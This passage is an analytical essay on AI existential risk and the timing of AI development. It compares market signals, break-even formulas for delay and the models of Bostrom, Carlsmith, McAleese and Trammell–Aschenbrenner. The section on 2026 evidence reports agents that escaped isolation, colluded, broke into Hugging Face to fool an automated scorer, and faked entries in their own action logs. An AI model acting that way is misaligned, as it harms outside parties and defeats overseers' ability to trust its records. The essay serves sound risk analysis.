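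Cowen has proposed watching the share prices of insurers and cybersecurity companies. Using figures he got from OpenAI's GPT Pro, he noted on Marginal Revolution that a fund of American insurers rose 12.0 per cent between 1 May and 3 September 2026, while the S&P 500 rose 7.3 per cent. Cybersecurity companies lost 8 to 10 per cent of their value after news of the Hugging Face break-in, and had regained most of it by early September. He suggested that the fall would have been larger if AI were about to do terrible things.

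Mowshowitz replied that month that the fall in cybersecurity shares made no sense. A spectacular break-in shows that the world needs more cybersecurity, so he would expect the firms that sell it to gain. He recalled that Nvidia's shares had dropped when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, although the model showed how useful Nvidia's chips were. If investors can misjudge whether news should raise or lower a share price, the size of a fall in cybersecurity shares is a poor gauge of danger.

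Cowen still has a fair question, which is whether people who dismiss an 8 per cent fall would also have dismissed a 90 per cent fall. Anyone who would have cited the larger fall should say in advance what price would change their mind. Yglesias, too, finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' bets look so much like the optimists'. Calm markets are decent evidence that investors don't expect AI to wreck the economy soon, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

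### The evidence of 2026

In 2023 Cowen complained that the pessimists had very little confirmed research to support their case, which he compared to pseudo-science. More evidence is available now. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

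In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep each one isolated. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

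The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had successfully faked, all on a small scale.

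Nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this, so it is misalignment in the ordinary sense. It also supports part of Mowshowitz's argument, because a goal as modest as passing a test led to unauthorised access, teamwork and concealment without anyone planning for it. But the agents' aims stayed narrow. Where they explained their tampering, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and they wrote their reasoning in text the investigators could read. The findings do not show agents seeking lasting power over people. However, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

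Cowen accepted that the problem was real and would be expensive to fix, but he thought the reaction was hysterical. He wanted those who were worried to state the expected cybersecurity costs as a share of GDP. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate of $100 billion a year in extra costs worldwide, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world economy. Among the alarmed people he quoted was Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation and said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cowen is asking what such incidents will cost over the next year or two, but low costs in that period would not rule out the danger that worries Cotra, which is the same behaviour in far more capable systems.

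There are only forecasts of the danger from AI itself. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Forbes Australia reported in November that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave no percentage in Toronto, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

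Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were doing just that. Cheating on a test is still far from taking and keeping control of the world, and no experiment has measured how likely AI is to do that. Hubinger and Christiano know the technology well, which gives their judgement some weight, but they are extrapolating. So is Cowen when he calls the danger distant, and he gave no numbers for extinction in the posts where he asked worriers for numbers.

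## When waiting raises or lowers total risk

Cowen's case against delay also assumes that waiting gives up more protection than it adds in safety. Testing that assumption means comparing two kinds of risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. For example, every year in which countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the first use of a new technology, and humanity faces it once, whenever it happens. Background risk behaves like a state risk and transition risk is a step risk, so waiting adds to background risk but may shrink transition risk if researchers use the time well.

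### The break-even point

We can compare launching advanced AI now with launching it in a year. Let A be the transition risk now, B the transition risk a year from now, r the background risk for the year, and f the share of background risk that safe AI would remove.

If AI arrives now, humanity gets through the year with probability (1 − A) × (1 − (1 − f) × r), because the transition has to go well and people still face whatever background risk remains. If AI arrives a year later, the probability is (1 − r) × (1 − B). From then on both worlds face the same dangers. Waiting is safer when the second probability is larger, and since r is small, that condition is approximately:

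A − B > f × r × (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the protection lost by delaying AI a year. It includes 1 − A because AI provides that protection only if its arrival doesn't end in catastrophe.

The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no published model. Read as an average lifespan, Cowen's guess that civilisation has 700 or 800 years left gives a background risk of about 0.13 per cent a year. Suppose transition risk is 10 per cent and safe AI would remove all background risk. A one-year delay then has to cut transition risk by about 0.12 percentage points. For a ten-year delay, the result depends on r and f as follows:

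| Background risk a year | Effect of safe AI on it | A ten-year delay pays if transition risk ends below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (Cowen's guess) | removes all of it | 8.8% |
| 0.13% | removes half | 9.4% |
| 0.13% | adds half as much again | 10.6% |
| 0.036% (Ord's estimates) | removes all of it | 9.7% |

If AI makes the other dangers worse, f is negative, and waiting lowers total risk even if the transition itself becomes slightly riskier. But the rule supports Cowen's argument if transition risk starts below about 1.3 per cent, because a ten-year delay at his rate of background risk then cannot lower total risk, even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

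Background risk during the delay may also be well above the long-run average. If weak AI had already pushed it to 1 per cent a year, and only strong AI could bring it back down, each year of waiting would have to cut a 10 per cent transition risk by about 0.9 points just to keep total risk from rising. Cowen's warning about delay is strongest in this situation.

### What a year of research might buy

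Nobody has measured how fast alignment research makes AI safer, but Stephen McAleese (2022) made a guess in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He gave a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) built in 2022 a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If researchers made steady progress and needed about 50 years to solve alignment, each year would lower that chance by one percentage point.

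McAleese compared that point with Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters, which total about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times lower. If these were the only dangers, he wrote, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without building up much state risk.

Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies change the calculation. McAleese treats these as step risks, because each arrives with a new capability. He adds up Ord's estimates for them and gets about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. The order of arrival then matters, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could protect people from the other risks. But rushing to build AI first leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the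 protective ones.

He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it if the danger from AI is comparatively low. His figures favour waiting. An 8 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 per cent a year, roughly a twelfth of the one-point reduction he expects from a year of research. But he claims only that the one-point estimate is of the right order of magnitude. If it is ten times too high, the two figures are nearly equal. He also expects diminishing returns to research, so the case for waiting should weaken as the delay goes on.

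Waiting can also make the transition more dangerous. If chips keep improving while developers hold back, cheap computing power accumulates, which McAleese calls a hardware overhang. Small teams without safety staff could then build systems that only rich companies could have afforded before, and more competitors would be harder to coordinate. He also worries that a war between great powers might wreck cooperation on AI even if it left plenty of survivors, and a longer wait allows more time for such a war to start. In either case, B could end up larger than A.

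### Whether faster progress is safer

The calculations so far hold background risk fixed, but technology changes it. Aschenbrenner modelled this before he replied to Cowen on AI, and Cowen posted the abstract of Aschenbrenner's first draft in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). In that draft, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run.

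*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) first uses a model in which each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress lowers the total because it shortens the time spent at each level without changing the yearly risk there. If technology stops advancing in this model, catastrophe eventually follows, because the yearly risk stays constant and any constant risk leads to catastrophe if it lasts long enough. The paper gives the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

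This helps only if the danger eventually falls. In the model it may, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises while a society is poor and falls once it is rich enough, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after similar claims about inequality and pollution. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in the model only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

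In their simulation, existential risk today is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small next to the estimates of the risk from AI's arrival. If the jump also added much more than one percentage point to that risk, it would do more harm than good.

The model also speeds up all technologies together, including vaccines and safety tools, whereas the dispute with Cowen concerns only AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous part reduces the chance of survival to zero. They also treat step risks separately. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running it sooner changes only the date of the disaster. They find that speed could raise or lower step risks, though sensible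 safety policy makes speed helpful in more cases.

Cowen posted the abstract of the paper's latest version on Marginal Revolution (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025), adding only "Self-recommending…". According to the abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". If you accept the model, that is good evidence against permanent stagnation, but it provides little evidence about holding back one technology for three years.

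Critics doubt that wealth brings safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first draft, one commenter argued that countries spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who weighs consumption against safety, so their model cannot account for that fear.

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that this is probably false. He calculates that if the risk is 20 per cent a century and never changes, the expected future is worth only about four times as much as one century of human life. The expected future is vast only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards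 is very low. At 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it. They offer the effect of wealth as a reason to believe it, and they believe their current model withstands the objection Thorstad made to an earlier draft. If Thorstad is still right, f is probably small, since even safe AI would leave most of the danger in place, and delay would do little harm. His argument also weakens the case for caution about AI, because extinction from AI would destroy less if humanity was going to die out fairly soon anyway.

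### Counting deaths from ageing

Speed looks far more attractive when the comparison includes people who would die of ordinary causes during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. Cowen linked to the paper and quoted its abstract without comment in the Marginal Revolution post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

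Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, but if they survive the launch, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of survival exceeds 40, which holds unless the chance that everyone dies is above about 97 per cent. That limit would fall to 33 per cent if successful AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60.

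His next model calculates the best time to launch AI. Before AI arrives people face a 2.5 per cent chance of death each year, and afterwards almost none, while safety work cuts the remaining transition risk by a fixed proportion each year. If that risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the best choice under his formula is to wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. An early launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens the best delay, unless life after AI would be much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens it.

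Bostrom then separates the time it takes to develop a superintelligence from a pause between having the system and putting it to full use. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. A pause of months or a few years at that point would improve safety more than slowing down earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, so developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

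Almost all the harm from delay in these models comes from individual deaths, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is about 19 times the background risk implied by Cowen's guess. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year, Bostrom's formula with this death rate gives a launch date when the risk falls below about 19 per cent. If the aim is instead to minimise existential risk, and safe AI would end all background risk, Cowen's 0.13 per cent a year replaces the death rate and the threshold drops to about 1.25 per cent. Starting from a transition risk of 10 per cent, the first calculation gives an immediate launch and the second a wait of about 20 years.

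The two answers differ because they rest on different values. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts effects on people who exist or will exist anyway and gives no weight to creating future people. On this view, the loss of later generations doesn't make human extinction any worse than the deaths of everyone alive. He leaves an analysis that counts those generations for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that counting them can make very long delays best if the delays lower existential risk. His paper therefore gives Cowen a separate reason to hurry, but doesn't support the claim that delay raises existential risk.

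Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission" in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. This lower rate is better for a short delay, because the harm of waiting a year depends on how many people die in that year. Bostrom's rate fits a 40-year average.

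Other critics objected that people want their children to live and humanity to continue, however long they themselves live. One pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In his simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Most people would reject the second outcome with horror, and the first is worse if you care at all whether anyone is left.

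Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a sensible ethics, so its consequences are worth knowing. He added that governments do far more for their living citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but the paper's surgery analogy is still misleading for anyone who cares about later generations, because a patient's death on the operating table, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent all later generations from existing.

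### Turning time into safety

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He takes a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and assumes that safe superintelligence would remove it, along with ordinary deaths. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight those deaths get. He thinks the first years of a delay would easily achieve this, but that decades of delay might not. This is a judgement about how much easy alignment work remains, which he has not measured either.

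He also criticises some supporters of a pause for sometimes talking as if it would be worthwhile even at a misalignment risk of 1 per cent or less, whatever the rate of progress, or for demanding something like a formal proof of safety before it ends. Under the break-even rule, either position can prolong a pause after its benefit has run out.

What people do during the pause matters as much as its length. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the research. Researchers would therefore need capable models and enough computing power to run them during the pause, and a ban on all AI work would take these tools away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade unless AI speeds up the work.

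A pause of that length would be hard to enforce. Governments can monitor large data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that this amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it. Even so, Carlsmith doubts that international limits on computing power would hold for decades, though he thinks they could hold for a few years.

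He is less pessimistic than Cowen about rivals cooperating. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one country rushes ahead and 10 per cent if neither does. A country that expects its rival to wait has good reason to wait too, because rushing would raise its own risk by 40 percentage points. But each side has to believe that the other will wait, and some leaders may not believe in the danger. Ending a pause safely would also be difficult, because international inspectors would need to see how a new model works and could leak its secrets to a competitor.

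A badly designed pause can leave the world worse off than no pause. For example, Bostrom says that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a worldwide pause would concentrate power in one government or coalition, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down, so that they can use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

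The break-even rule helps show which of these problems matter most. With a transition risk of 10 per cent and Cowen's background risk, a three-year pause gives up about 0.36 percentage points of protection. If McAleese's guess about research is right, the pause cuts transition risk by three points, far more than it gives up. If companies spend the three years preparing bigger training runs, as Aschenbrenner feared they would during a six-month pause, the pause may not reduce transition risk at all. If cheaper chips and new competitors add two points to transition risk, the pause does serious harm, more through that increase than through the lost protection against pandemics and war. A government that wants a pause therefore has to decide in advance who will do the safety research, which models they can use, and what results would end the pause.
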